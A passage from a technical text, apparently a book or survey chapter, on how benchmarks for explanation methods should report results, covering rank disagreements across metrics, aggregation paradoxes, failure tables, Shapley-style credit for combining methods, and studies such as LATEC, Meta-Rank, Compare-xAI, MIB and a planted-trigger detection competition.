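Once a benchmark passes these checks, its builders can report the results as a ranking or as a record of failures. A ranking shows which method did best, which helps someone who has to pick one quickly. A record of failures shows where each method goes wrong and which cases all of them fail on. This helps people decide whether to trust an explanation and gives researchers problems to work on. Builders can produce both from the same scores, but to rank the methods they also have to decide how much each test should count.

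### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark called LATEC, one of the largest comparisons so far. It covers 17 explanation methods and three kinds of input: flat images, 3D medical scans, and point clouds, which describe an object as a set of points in space. It uses three data sets and three network architectures for each kind of input. Of its 20 metrics, 11 measure faithfulness, 6 robustness and 3 complexity, meaning how concise an explanation is. Some methods don't work on every network, which leaves 7,560 combinations of method, network, data set and metric.

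The metrics often contradicted each other. The next table shows how six of the methods ranked for robustness on images, where 1 is best and 17 is worst.

| Method | Local Lipschitz Estimate | Max-Sensitivity | Continuity | Relative stability (three versions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 4.2 |
| Gradient | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3, 3, 3 | 5.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 12 | 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 6.5 |
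| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 5 | 7 | 12, 11, 11 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 13 | 11, 12, 12 | 8.3 |
| KernelSHAP | 17 | 17 | 5 | 16, 16, 16 | 14.5 |

Integrated gradients came first on two metrics and 11th or lower on the other four. A paper that used only one metric could present it as the most robust method or as worse than average.

Klein and colleagues also tested whether metrics for the same property agreed on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. On images, they usually did for KernelSHAP and expected gradients, but for occlusion, DeepLIFT and two other methods, they did in only about 27% of cases. Metrics can also agree that a method is poor, and they mostly ranked KernelSHAP among the worst.

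Expected gradients, the version of integrated gradients that averages over many starting inputs, did best overall because it usually ranked high for both faithfulness and robustness. The team recommends trying it first, especially when a single starting input is hard to choose. None of the 18 earlier studies the team reviewed had tested it.

Expected gradients has a narrow lead that depends on what is counted. For faithfulness on images, a version of DeepLIFT that also averages over many starting inputs had a better average rank. For faithfulness on point clouds, expected gradients had an average rank of 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the middle. Its average robustness rank on images also benefits from the three relative stability metrics, which are so closely related that they rank almost every method the same way. Counting them as one metric shrinks its lead over the next-best method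 from 1.3 places to 0.6.

Expected gradients also came last on all three complexity metrics for images. Klein and colleagues distrust these metrics because they treat each pixel separately, so a few scattered pixels count as simpler than one compact region.

Rankings depended heavily on the kind of input. LIME's average rank for faithfulness was 14.7 out of 17 on images but 5.2 out of 14 on point clouds, the best average of any method there. For a given kind of input, rankings were mostly similar across data sets and networks.

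### Eight methods in 26 settings

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, found much less consistency. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, uses removal tests to compare eight methods on six network architectures and four image data sets. They tested 13 pairs of network and data set, each in two ways, removing the highest-scoring pixels first or the lowest-scoring pixels first, for a total of 26 settings. They checked how often the rankings from two settings correlated above 0.8.

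| What differed between the two settings | Correlations above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The data set | 5 of 18 |
| The order of removal | 0 of 9 |

For example, guided backpropagation did very well on a VGG-19 network trained on ImageNet, but was third-worst on a VGG-19 trained on photographs of food. ROAD, which fills in the removed pixels less visibly, did not help, since none of the correlations among the four settings tested with it exceeded 0.8. The rankings agreed well only across stages of the same training run. For one ResNet-18, they were almost identical after 100, 150 and 200 passes through the data.

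A threshold of 0.8 is strict for eight methods. If two rankings are the same except that the first and fourth methods trade places, their correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times (3^2 + 3^2)}{8 \times (8^2 - 1)} \approx 0.79$$

The counts in the table therefore don't show that the rankings were unrelated, but a swap like this would still change which method ranks first on the benchmark.

The choice of methods may explain why Klein and colleagues found more agreement. They included methods, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, that did badly on almost every image network, and having the same methods at the bottom makes rankings look alike. Duan and colleagues' eight methods all work backwards through the network from its output, and several are closely related, so small differences can change their order.

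To get one leaderboard from the 26 rankings, Duan and colleagues calculate the share of settings $P_{pq}$ in which method $p$ beats method $q$. They then look for scores $\kappa$ that satisfy

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P_{pq}}{1 - P_{pq}}$$

for every pair. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so the scores are generally a compromise. Gradient times input came first with 2.32, followed by integrated gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. DeconvNet came last with −3.97.

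The gap of 0.25 between the top two methods corresponds to the first beating the second in about 56% of settings, or roughly 15 of 26. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time, even if the settings were independent. The leaderboard also hides the disagreement that the team had just documented. Layer-wise relevance propagation ranks fifth overall, but it was the worst method for an Inception-v4 network on ImageNet when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first.

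### How a third method can change the winner

Average ranks have another problem, even when every measurement is exact. Adding a method can reverse the order of two others. Suppose method A beats method B on three tests and B beats A on two. A leads with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. If method C is added, and it comes last on the first three tests and between B and A on the other two, A's average rank becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6. B now leads, although neither A's nor B's results have changed.

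| Methods in the benchmark | Method | Rank on tests 1 to 3 | Rank on tests 4 and 5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| | B | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| A, B and C | A | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| | B | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| | C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. C finishes directly behind B on every test, as a slightly worse copy of B would, so B's developers could take first place by submitting such a copy.

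In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) show that the same problem affects a common significance test for comparing algorithms. Whether the difference between two algorithms is significant can depend on which others are in the experiment. They recommend tests that use only the results of the two algorithms being compared, such as the sign test, which counts how often each one wins.

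Counting wins keeps A ahead in the example. A beats B by three tests to two, A beats C by three to two, and B beats C on all five. But counting wins can also produce a circle. *Better than Average* (2021), a paper on comparing language systems, gives an example with three tests, which works if the scores are as follows:

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
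| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each by two tests to one. B is the better system when only A and B are compared, but adding C makes all three equal. (The paper prints C's scores as 3, 2 and 1, which produces ties instead of this cycle.)

No way of combining rankings avoids every such problem. In 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can always meet four conditions: produce a consistent order, respect unanimous results, stop any single test from deciding everything, and compare two options only by how the tests rank those two. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) uses a theorem by Amartya Sen to look for benchmarks that escape the problem. With an odd number of tests and no ties, counting wins gives a consistent order if, in every set of three methods, at least one never comes first, never comes last, or never comes in the middle. The five-test example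 meets this condition because C never comes first.

These reversals may be rare in large benchmarks. *Better than Average* searched real results for sets of three systems like the one above and found none when it used more than ten test items. Reversals are more likely in benchmarks with five or ten kinds of test. If every test uses the same scale, such as the share of triggers found, builders can avoid reversals by averaging scores instead of ranks. The difference between A's average and B's then stays the same when other methods are added. Klein and colleagues used ranks because their metrics had no common scale.

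### Arguments for and against leaderboards

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 23.5% of the 34 respondents said they hadn't known which method to choose, and those who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques. A table with a dozen columns may not help someone who needs a heat map quickly, and without a ranking that person may choose the most popular method.

A leaderboard can also give researchers a common goal. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, recalls that everybody in computer vision accepted progress on ImageNet as progress in the field, and hopes that explanation research will find a similar challenge. Casper and colleagues provided a small-scale example when they used planted triggers to turn the vague aim of helping people find faults into a success rate, which another team then improved.

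But Srinivas adds that researchers first have to agree on the field's goals. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for tools that locate mechanisms inside neural networks, describes any benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important". Most people would agree that an image classifier should recognize dogs, but many would dispute that a small area under a deletion curve makes an explanation good.

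Moshkovitz and colleagues think that trying many explanation methods is unlikely to lead to agreement. Some researchers expect it to, because deep learning also advanced before anyone had a good theory of it. But researchers who study explanations have no signal of progress as clear as rising accuracy was for deep learning.

Competition would also encourage researchers to target scores that are easy to raise. Hsia and colleagues raised removal scores with a wrapper that left the classifier's normal predictions unchanged, and blurring a finished map can improve its score on several tests. If a leaderboard rewards these scores, researchers will put some of their effort into such tricks instead of better explanations, even if nobody intends to cheat.

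A leaderboard can also make researchers less careful. In image classification, a bad idea usually lowers accuracy, so people can try things quickly without much theory. But a wrong explanation can score well on a leaderboard for explanations. Researchers who rely on it to catch bad ideas in the same way may skip the experiments that would have exposed their mistake, such as changing the feature that an explanation highlights and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

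The case for ranking methods is strongest when the score is the outcome people want, such as whether an engineer found the planted trigger. It is much weaker for indirect measures like removal scores, because even if everyone agreed on which method scored best, its explanations might still be bad.

### One test for each kind of failure

Software developers look at which tests a program fails and seldom rank programs by the share of tests they pass. *Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to more than 16 explanation methods and 22 tests. Each test checks one thing that a user would expect from an explanation. The paper excludes tests for which two opposite explanations could both be right.

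In one test, a model predicts 80 if a patient has both a cough and a fever, and 0 otherwise. A method passes if it gives the two symptoms equal importance. In another test, the model adds 10 to that prediction whenever the patient has a cough, so the cough should score higher than the fever. Neither test requires particular numbers, so two methods can give different scores and still pass.

Belaid and colleagues sort the tests into five categories: fidelity, fragility (whether someone can deliberately manipulate the explanation), stability, simplicity and stress (large or difficult data). No method passed every test. The median method failed 17.6% of its tests outright and partly failed another 38.7%.

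The team also averages the five categories into one overall score for non-experts, which hides most of the differences the tests found. The gap between a method's best and worst category averaged 71.9 percentage points, yet half of the methods look almost interchangeable, with overall scores between 0.70 and 0.85. The weights are also arbitrary. The paper's list of example tests has six for fidelity and one for fragility, so if those tests were used, the fragility test would count as much as all six fidelity tests together.

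Missing results also distort the average, because a typical method could run on only about 12 of the tests. Suppose method X runs on 20 tests and passes 15, including all ten easy ones. Method Y runs only on the ten easy tests and passes eight. Y's average is 80% and X's is 75%, although X passed every test that Y passed and the two that Y failed.

Lee and colleagues, whose hand-built networks also isolate one behaviour each, say they do not offer a definitive ranking, and their results support this decision. When one feature changes another's weight, the average errors of Shapley sampling, LIME and KernelSHAP are within 0.055 of each other, but their standard deviations over five runs are 0.067, 0.082 and 0.108, so the order of these three could easily be due to chance.

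A record of failures covers only the failures that someone thought to test, but readers can mistake a long list of passes for a guarantee. Belaid and colleagues ran each test only once, with no fixed random seed, to imitate users who run a method once and trust the result. A single run cannot show whether a method always fails or failed by chance.

### Treating variation as a result

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, want benchmarks to report differences between methods as findings, whereas most benchmarks try to average them away. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared each network's heat maps before and after fine-tuning, the stage in which more of its layers adapt to the X-rays. Their main measure is the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one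 highlights, so 1 means no change. They made the maps with two relatives of Grad-CAM, using only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ | Standard deviation across the two methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.067 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.005 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.068 |

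InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 has the most stable with Grad-CAM++. A company could therefore make InceptionV3 look best by reporting only the LayerCAM results. ResNet50V2 ranks last with both methods, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the change in ranking when they call it a complete reversal.

Elangovan and Ting propose that leaderboards report the variance of each network's score across methods, which is the square of the last column, and penalize networks with a high variance. Reporting the variance is a good idea because readers can see when a conclusion depends on the method. Penalizing high variance is harder to justify. A network that scored 0.2 with both methods would have zero variance and avoid the penalty, even though its explanations changed almost completely. Elangovan and Ting also accept that two methods can disagree because they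 measure different things. And fine-tuning changes the network, so a faithful map may have to change even when the prediction stays correct.

### What a single method can hide

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, describe a field that keeps no record of failures. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers, and its answers agreed with a human check of 100 papers 98% of the time. In 86% of the papers, the researchers used only one explanation method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate the explanations, and most reported only one to three successes, typically without reporting whether other cases had failed.

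The team then ran its own benchmark on transcription factors, which are proteins that attach to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each one tends to attach at a short pattern of DNA letters called a motif. The team trained three kinds of model to predict whether a factor attaches to a stretch of DNA, and explained the predictions with five methods. It compared the highest-scoring stretch of each explanation with the motif's known position. A score of 1 means they overlap completely, and 0 means they don't overlap. These are the results for one of the models:

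| Transcription factor | Why the team chose it | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear motif | Median above 0.5 for every method |
| MAX | Long, clear motif | Medians mostly 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | Short, variable motif | Medians mostly 0.2 to 0.4, but near 0 for one method |
| SP1 | Attaches in regions rich in the letters G and C | Near 0 for every method |
| TBP | Attaches in regions rich in the letters A and T | Near 0 for every method |

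The exception on GATA1 was the categorical Jacobian, which measures how changing one letter affects the model's predictions at other positions. A laboratory that used only this method might conclude that the model had not learned the motif. The methods also disagreed about which positions mattered, and no pair reached an average rank correlation of 0.4. The closest pair had an average overlap of 0.494 on their top 20 positions, which corresponds to about 13 shared positions. Zhou and colleagues describe this as agreement on fewer than half of the positions, but their measure divides the shared positions by all the positions on either list.

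The failures on SP1 and TBP are harder to interpret because the reference marks where the protein attaches, which may not be what the model uses. If the model predicts SP1 from the amount of G and C in the whole region, a correct explanation would not single out the motif. All the methods also scored close to 1, the worst possible score, in the team's deletion test. But scores that high mean the model stayed confident even after most of the letters were masked, so almost any order of removal might have scored badly. Comparing with a random order, as the team's own guidelines recommend, would show whether this is the case.

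Under the guidelines, researchers should use at least three methods of different kinds in every study, report results for all test cases, and explain how they chose any examples they show. For laboratory experiments, they should choose targets at random from the full range of scores, register them in advance, and publish the failures. Using three methods would have exposed the problem on GATA1 but would not have been enough for SP1 and TBP, where all five methods failed, so researchers also need to report results for each kind of case.

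### A format for publishing results

A benchmark can report failures in a table with one row for each kind of case and one column for each method. The next table uses invented numbers to show the share of cases in which each method revealed what the network was using. Each row covers 40 independent cases, and one standard error follows each figure.

| What the network does | Method A | Method B | Method C | Edge detector |
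|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the background | 90% ± 5 | 70% ± 7 | 60% ± 8 | 20% ± 6 |
| Needs only one of two cues | 10% ± 5 | 60% ± 8 | 50% ± 8 | 5% ± 3 |
| Responds to a missing feature | 5% ± 3 | 10% ± 5 | 5% ± 3 | 5% ± 3 |
| Relies on texture | 70% ± 7 | 70% ± 7 | Cannot run | 20% ± 6 |

No method solves the third row, since even method B's score is within noise of an edge detector's. Builders should list such cases separately, with an example of each, so that users know what no available method will catch. A method that gives no answer does not mislead anyone, so builders should also report "cannot run" separately from 0%.

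The better choice between methods A and B depends on the user's cases. Consider someone who meets only the first two kinds, and let $w$ be the share in which either of two cues is enough. Method A is better if

$$90(1-w) + 10w > 70(1-w) + 60w$$

which is true when $w$ is below 2/7, or about 29%. An overall ranking would have to assume a value of $w$ for every reader. If builders publish the rows, readers can use their own.

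A ranking is still warranted if its leads are larger than their uncertainty, as the earlier checks require, and it also meets these conditions:

1. It covers one task, which its title names.
2. The builders set the weight of each kind of case before seeing the results, based on how often it occurs in the intended use. They can skip this step if one method does at least as well as the others on every kind.
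3. The order stays the same when the builders leave out any one method or any one kind of case.
4. The winner beats the trivial comparators by enough to be useful.

In the invented table, method A leads method B by 20 points on networks that rely on the background, with a standard error of about 9 points. That lead would support ranking A above B on this task, but not overall. Method B scores higher than method C in every row where both run, so B would have the higher overall score under any weighting of those rows. But each of those leads is smaller than its standard error, so the builders would need more cases before they could rank B above C.

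## Giving credit to methods that find different things

Rankings score each method as if people would use it alone, but someone searching a model for faults can run several. Even a method that finds few faults is worth running if the others miss those faults.

### Ten faults and three methods

Suppose a benchmark's builders plant ten faults in a model. Method A finds faults 1 to 6, method B finds faults 1 to 5, and method C finds faults 7 to 9. If we rank the methods by how many faults each finds, C comes last with three. But A and C together find nine faults, while A and B together find only six, because A already finds every fault that B finds.

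The coverage of a set of methods $S$ is the number of faults that at least one of them finds. If $F_i$ is the set of faults that method $i$ finds, then

$$v(S) = \Big|\bigcup_{i \in S} F_i\Big|$$

The marginal contribution of method $i$ to a set $S$ of other methods is the coverage it adds, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. C finds three faults that A and B both miss, while B finds none that A and C both miss.

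Shared credit divides each fault equally among the methods that find it. A and B each get half of faults 1 to 5, A gets all of fault 6, and C gets all of faults 7 to 9. These totals are the methods' Shapley values, with the methods as players and coverage as the payoff. A method's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders of adding the methods, when each fault is credited to the first method that finds it. If two methods find the same fault, each comes first in half the orders, so each gets half the credit.

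| Method | Faults found alone | Faults added to the other two methods | Shared credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Someone who can run only one method should pick A, which finds the most on its own. Someone with time for two should compare the coverage of each pair, which is 9 for A and C, 8 for B and C, and 6 for A and B. Someone who already uses A and B should look at C's marginal contribution. Shared credit is useful for dividing something fixed, such as prize money, among the people who developed the methods. It is a poor guide to which methods to run, because B gets only half a point less than C even though B finds nothing that A misses.

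Marginal contribution and shared credit both depend on which other methods are in the benchmark. If someone submits a copy of A, each copy's marginal contribution is zero, and A's shared credit falls from 3.5 to 2.17, which puts C in first place. But the two copies' combined shared credit is 4.33, so a team could gain credit by entering the same method under two names. Benchmark builders can prevent this by treating all versions of a method as one entry when they divide the credit.

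They should also keep publishing each method's individual score, because a method with a marginal contribution of zero can still be useful. If A needs the model's weights and an auditor doesn't have them, the auditor can still find eight faults with B and C.

### Nine tools together

In Casper and colleagues' survey on planted triggers, one group of participants saw the images from all nine feature synthesis tools. This group did better on average than any group that saw a single tool's images, but the difference was not statistically significant.

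The team attributes this to the different assumptions built into each tool about what a trigger looks like. A tool that draws with a pretrained image generator tends to produce recognizable objects, but it may be unable to draw something unlike the generator's training data. A tool that adjusts pixels with few constraints can produce stranger shapes, though people may not recognize them. SNAFUE can only return images from its collection. Even when the team added the four patch triggers to that collection, SNAFUE's ten best images included the right one in only two of the four cases. Since it is hard to predict which tool will fail on which trigger, Casper and colleagues recommend building a toolbox instead of looking for a single "silver bullet".

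The survey doesn't show whether variety or quantity helped, because the combined group saw the images from all nine tools, about 90 per question, while the other groups saw ten. Showing one group 90 images from the best tool and another group ten images drawn from all nine tools could have separated the two effects.

The combined images had a success rate of 49%, which entrants in the 2024 competition also had to beat. In their report on the competition, Casper and colleagues show the entries' results next to those of the nine original tools and the combination. Yun and colleagues beat the combination of all nine tools by improving just one.

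The organizers still favour a toolbox, because each of the four featured entries beat each of the others on something. They also say that combinations tend to beat individual methods, but they cite the original study for this, where the lead was not significant. They report each entry's results separately, so we don't know whether the winning tool would do even better when combined with the others.

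The competition's four secret triggers show how the different kinds of credit work on real results:

| Team | Triggers found | Shared credit | Triggers added to the other teams' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolson | 4 | 1.12 | 0 |
| Yun and colleagues | 4 | 1.12 | 0 |
| Moore and colleagues | 3 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | 3 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Nguyen | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

The organizers had announced a similar rule for the prize money, splitting the prize for each secret trigger among everyone who identified it. Here, shared credit ranks the teams in the same order as a simple count of triggers found. Marginal contribution is zero for every team, because the other four teams together found all the triggers. Moore and colleagues missed the carrot, and Tagade and Rumbelow missed the potted plant, so those two teams together found every trigger.

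### Combining methods that locate circuits

*MIB* includes a test of methods that locate circuits in language models. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that is supposed to carry out a task. One task is to complete "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

A method scores each connection by its importance to the task. The benchmark keeps the share $k$ of connections with the highest scores, which form the circuit $C_k$. It sets the rest to the values they would have for an altered prompt, such as one with different names. It then measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the altered prompt. Call this preference $m$, and let $N$ be the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every connection altered. The circuit's faithfulness is

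$$f(k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The benchmark summarizes this over many circuit sizes in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) should be high, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) should be close to 0. A circuit can have a faithfulness $f$ above 1 if it leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer. If $f$ is 2 at every circuit size, CPR is 2 and CMD is 1, whereas circuits that match the model exactly have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. CPR therefore suits someone looking for the parts that promote an answer, and CMD suits someone who wants to explain everything the model does on the task.

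*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to a competition based on this benchmark. The entry combines four methods. Three are related and estimate how the output would change if one connection took its value from the altered prompt. The fourth, edge pruning, trains a mask over the connections, starting from the scores of the best existing method. The next table shows averages over three model-task pairs on the private test set.

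| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing method | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of the three related methods | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge pruning | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 1.83 | 0.03 |

(For a single series of circuits, CPR cannot differ from 1 by more than CMD, so the two columns must describe circuits chosen in different ways.)

The full combination raised CPR by 0.24, or 15%, over the best existing method. But edge pruning alone reached 1.75, so averaging it with the other three methods added only 0.08, compared with 0.15 on the public test set. Averaging the three related methods gave no overall gain, because it helped on two of the pairs and hurt on the third. This fits the idea that a combination needs methods that make different errors, though three pairs are too few to be sure.

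*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry was clearly best. The combination had the strongest CPR scores. Another entry, which dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data, had a lower CMD on two of the three pairs. The organizers did not compare how much computation the entries used, so it is hard to judge whether the gain in CPR was worth running four methods.

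Mondorf and colleagues also tried giving each connection the highest score from any method. This resembles coverage because one method is enough to keep a connection. Taking the lowest score instead keeps a connection only if every method scores it highly. The plain average of the methods' scores worked best.

### When averaging attributions helps

Researchers have also averaged attribution maps. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, prove that an average is at least as accurate as a typical method, provided there is one true explanation $T$. If $E_1, \dots, E_J$ are the maps and $\bar{E}$ is their average, then

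$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|E_j - T\|^2 = \|\bar{E} - T\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|E_j - \bar{E}\|^2$$

The left side is the methods' average error. The first term on the right is the error of the average map, and the second measures how much the maps differ. The second term can't be negative, so the average map's error is never larger than the methods' average error.

But the average can be worse than the best method. Suppose the true score of a feature is 4. If two methods give 2 and 6, their average is right. If they give 4 and 8, their average is 6, and its squared error is 4. This is lower than the methods' average squared error of 8, but higher than that of the first method, which has no error.

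The assumption that there is one true explanation fails when methods compute different things. Rieger and Hansen scale each map to add up to 1 before averaging. For the investor in the earlier example, the gradient gives the two investments 10% and 90%, gradient times input gives them 68% and 32%, and the average is 39% and 61%. The average doesn't show where the next unit of money should go or where the predicted capital comes from. The formula still holds, whichever of the two explanations we call true, but someone who wants to know where the next unit of money should go should use the gradient alone.

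Averaging makes more sense for methods that estimate the same quantity, such as KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling, if their errors partly cancel out. It cannot remove an error they all share.

Rieger and Hansen tested an average of five explanation methods on five ImageNet networks, using a removal test that replaces whole regions of the image. The average beat the best single method by 0.5 to 3.3 points on four networks and tied with it on the fifth. On small pictures of handwritten digits, it only matched the best methods. The ImageNet gains may come partly from smoothing, since blurring an explanation map can also improve removal scores. Comparing the average with a blurred version of the best single map would help show how much of the gain comes from smoothing.

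Averaging also made explanations harder to manipulate. Slightly altering images to make their maps look like a different image's map raised the correlation with that map by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods, compared with 0.54 for an average of three methods.

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose the weights separately for each prediction instead of weighting all methods equally. One of their goals is low infidelity, which measures how badly the scores $\phi$ predict the effect of random alterations $I$ to the input:

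$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

They chose the weights using 50 alterations and tested them on 200 new ones. The table shows the infidelity of combinations of seven methods.

| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Optimized weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
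| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Swin-T | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain average was slightly worse than the best single method on four networks and clearly worse on DeiT. The best method was SmoothGrad on three networks and Grad-CAM on two, so the average may still be a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which method is best.

Optimized weights reduced infidelity by 7% to 13% compared with the best single method. But the optimizer could choose different weights for each image, while the single method was the same for every image. A fairer baseline would use the same 50 alterations to pick one method for each image. Any remaining improvement would come from combining methods rather than choosing among them.

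The gains also depended on the test. On ROAD, the removal test that fills in missing pixels less visibly, weights optimized only for infidelity did worse than the best individual method at all three levels of removal. Weights optimized for both infidelity and stability did better than every individual method.

Decker and colleagues found that the best weights vary greatly between images, often over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. One map may therefore be mostly Grad-CAM and the next mostly SmoothGrad. This is acceptable if users want scores that predict the effect of a particular alteration, because the optimization target is the same for every image. It is confusing if they assume the maps measure what one of the original methods measures.

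### Extra guesses and extra output

Combining methods can raise coverage through luck alone. On a question with eight options, one random guess is right 12.5% of the time. Three independent random guesses include the right answer

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^3 \approx 33\%$$

of the time, and nine include it 70% of the time. Every participant in the trigger survey gave one answer per question, including those who saw all nine tools' images, so extra guesses do not explain the combined group's result.

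Lucky guesses would matter if someone calculated coverage from the nine separate surveys. Suppose a tool counts as finding a trigger when its group's success rate is significantly above 12.5% at the 5% level. If no tool reveals the trigger, the chance that at least one of the nine passes anyway is $1 - 0.95^9$, or 37%. The risk could be higher, because people don't guess evenly. Casper and colleagues suspect that some participants who saw TABOR's noisy images picked the right option only because it looked slightly more like the noise than the other options did. Benchmark builders can use a stricter threshold, such as 0.05/9 (about 0.6%), or repeat each apparent success with new participants.

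When people search without a list of options, the extra guesses become false alarms that someone has to check. Suppose method A reports its six real faults and four false ones, and method C reports its three real faults and 20 false ones. An auditor would check fewer than two reports per real fault with A and almost eight with C. C is still worth adding if finding another fault is worth more than eight checks. The auditor could reduce false alarms by accepting only faults that at least two methods report, but in the ten-fault example this would leave only faults 1 to 5, and A alone finds six.

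More output can also make the useful part harder to notice. Casper and colleagues think this is why images of ten inner units worked less well than images of the output unit, since many inner units respond to features that have little to do with the trigger. AuditBench's investigators also sometimes left useful tools unused or followed false leads from other tools.

On the podcast AXRP, Stephen Casper told the host, Daniel Filan, that even one tool's images can mislead people. For the fork trigger, one tool produced what looked like a pile of spaghetti in front of grey stripes that resembled a fork's tines. Participants tended to choose "bowl", apparently because they looked at the object in the middle. Casper thought he would have chosen "fork", because he knows that networks often react strongly to stripes. People need time to gain this kind of experience with each tool. Casper argued for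 a toolbox in the interview too, but added that a bloated one adds to the work of making AI safe if nobody knows which tools are likely to work.

### Rules for scoring combinations

Builders can give credit for new findings without rewarding extra guesses by following these rules:

1. Publish each method's result on every case, including its false alarms. Two methods that each find half of the faults could together find anywhere from half to all of them, and their average scores don't show which.
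2. Add a combined entry, and decide how it will combine the methods before seeing any results. Compare it with the best single method rather than the average one.
3. Fix the inspection budget. A combination and a single method should get the same number of images or reports, the same time and the same number of guesses. If combining methods takes more computing time, report that too.
4. Score each newcomer by the coverage it adds to the methods already in the benchmark, and publish this next to its score alone. Count a new fault only if the method finds it again in a fresh run.
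5. Give the best existing method a second run with the newcomer's budget, and report how much coverage that adds.

A new method should be compared with a second run of an existing one, because running any method for longer may turn up something new. Suppose a benchmark already includes A and B, and a team submits C. C adds faults 7, 8 and 9, while a second run of A adds only fault 7. C's advantage over rerunning A is therefore two faults instead of three. If C and the second run were equally good, both of those faults would favour C a quarter of the time by chance, so the benchmark's builders would need more than ten faults to show that C is the better addition.
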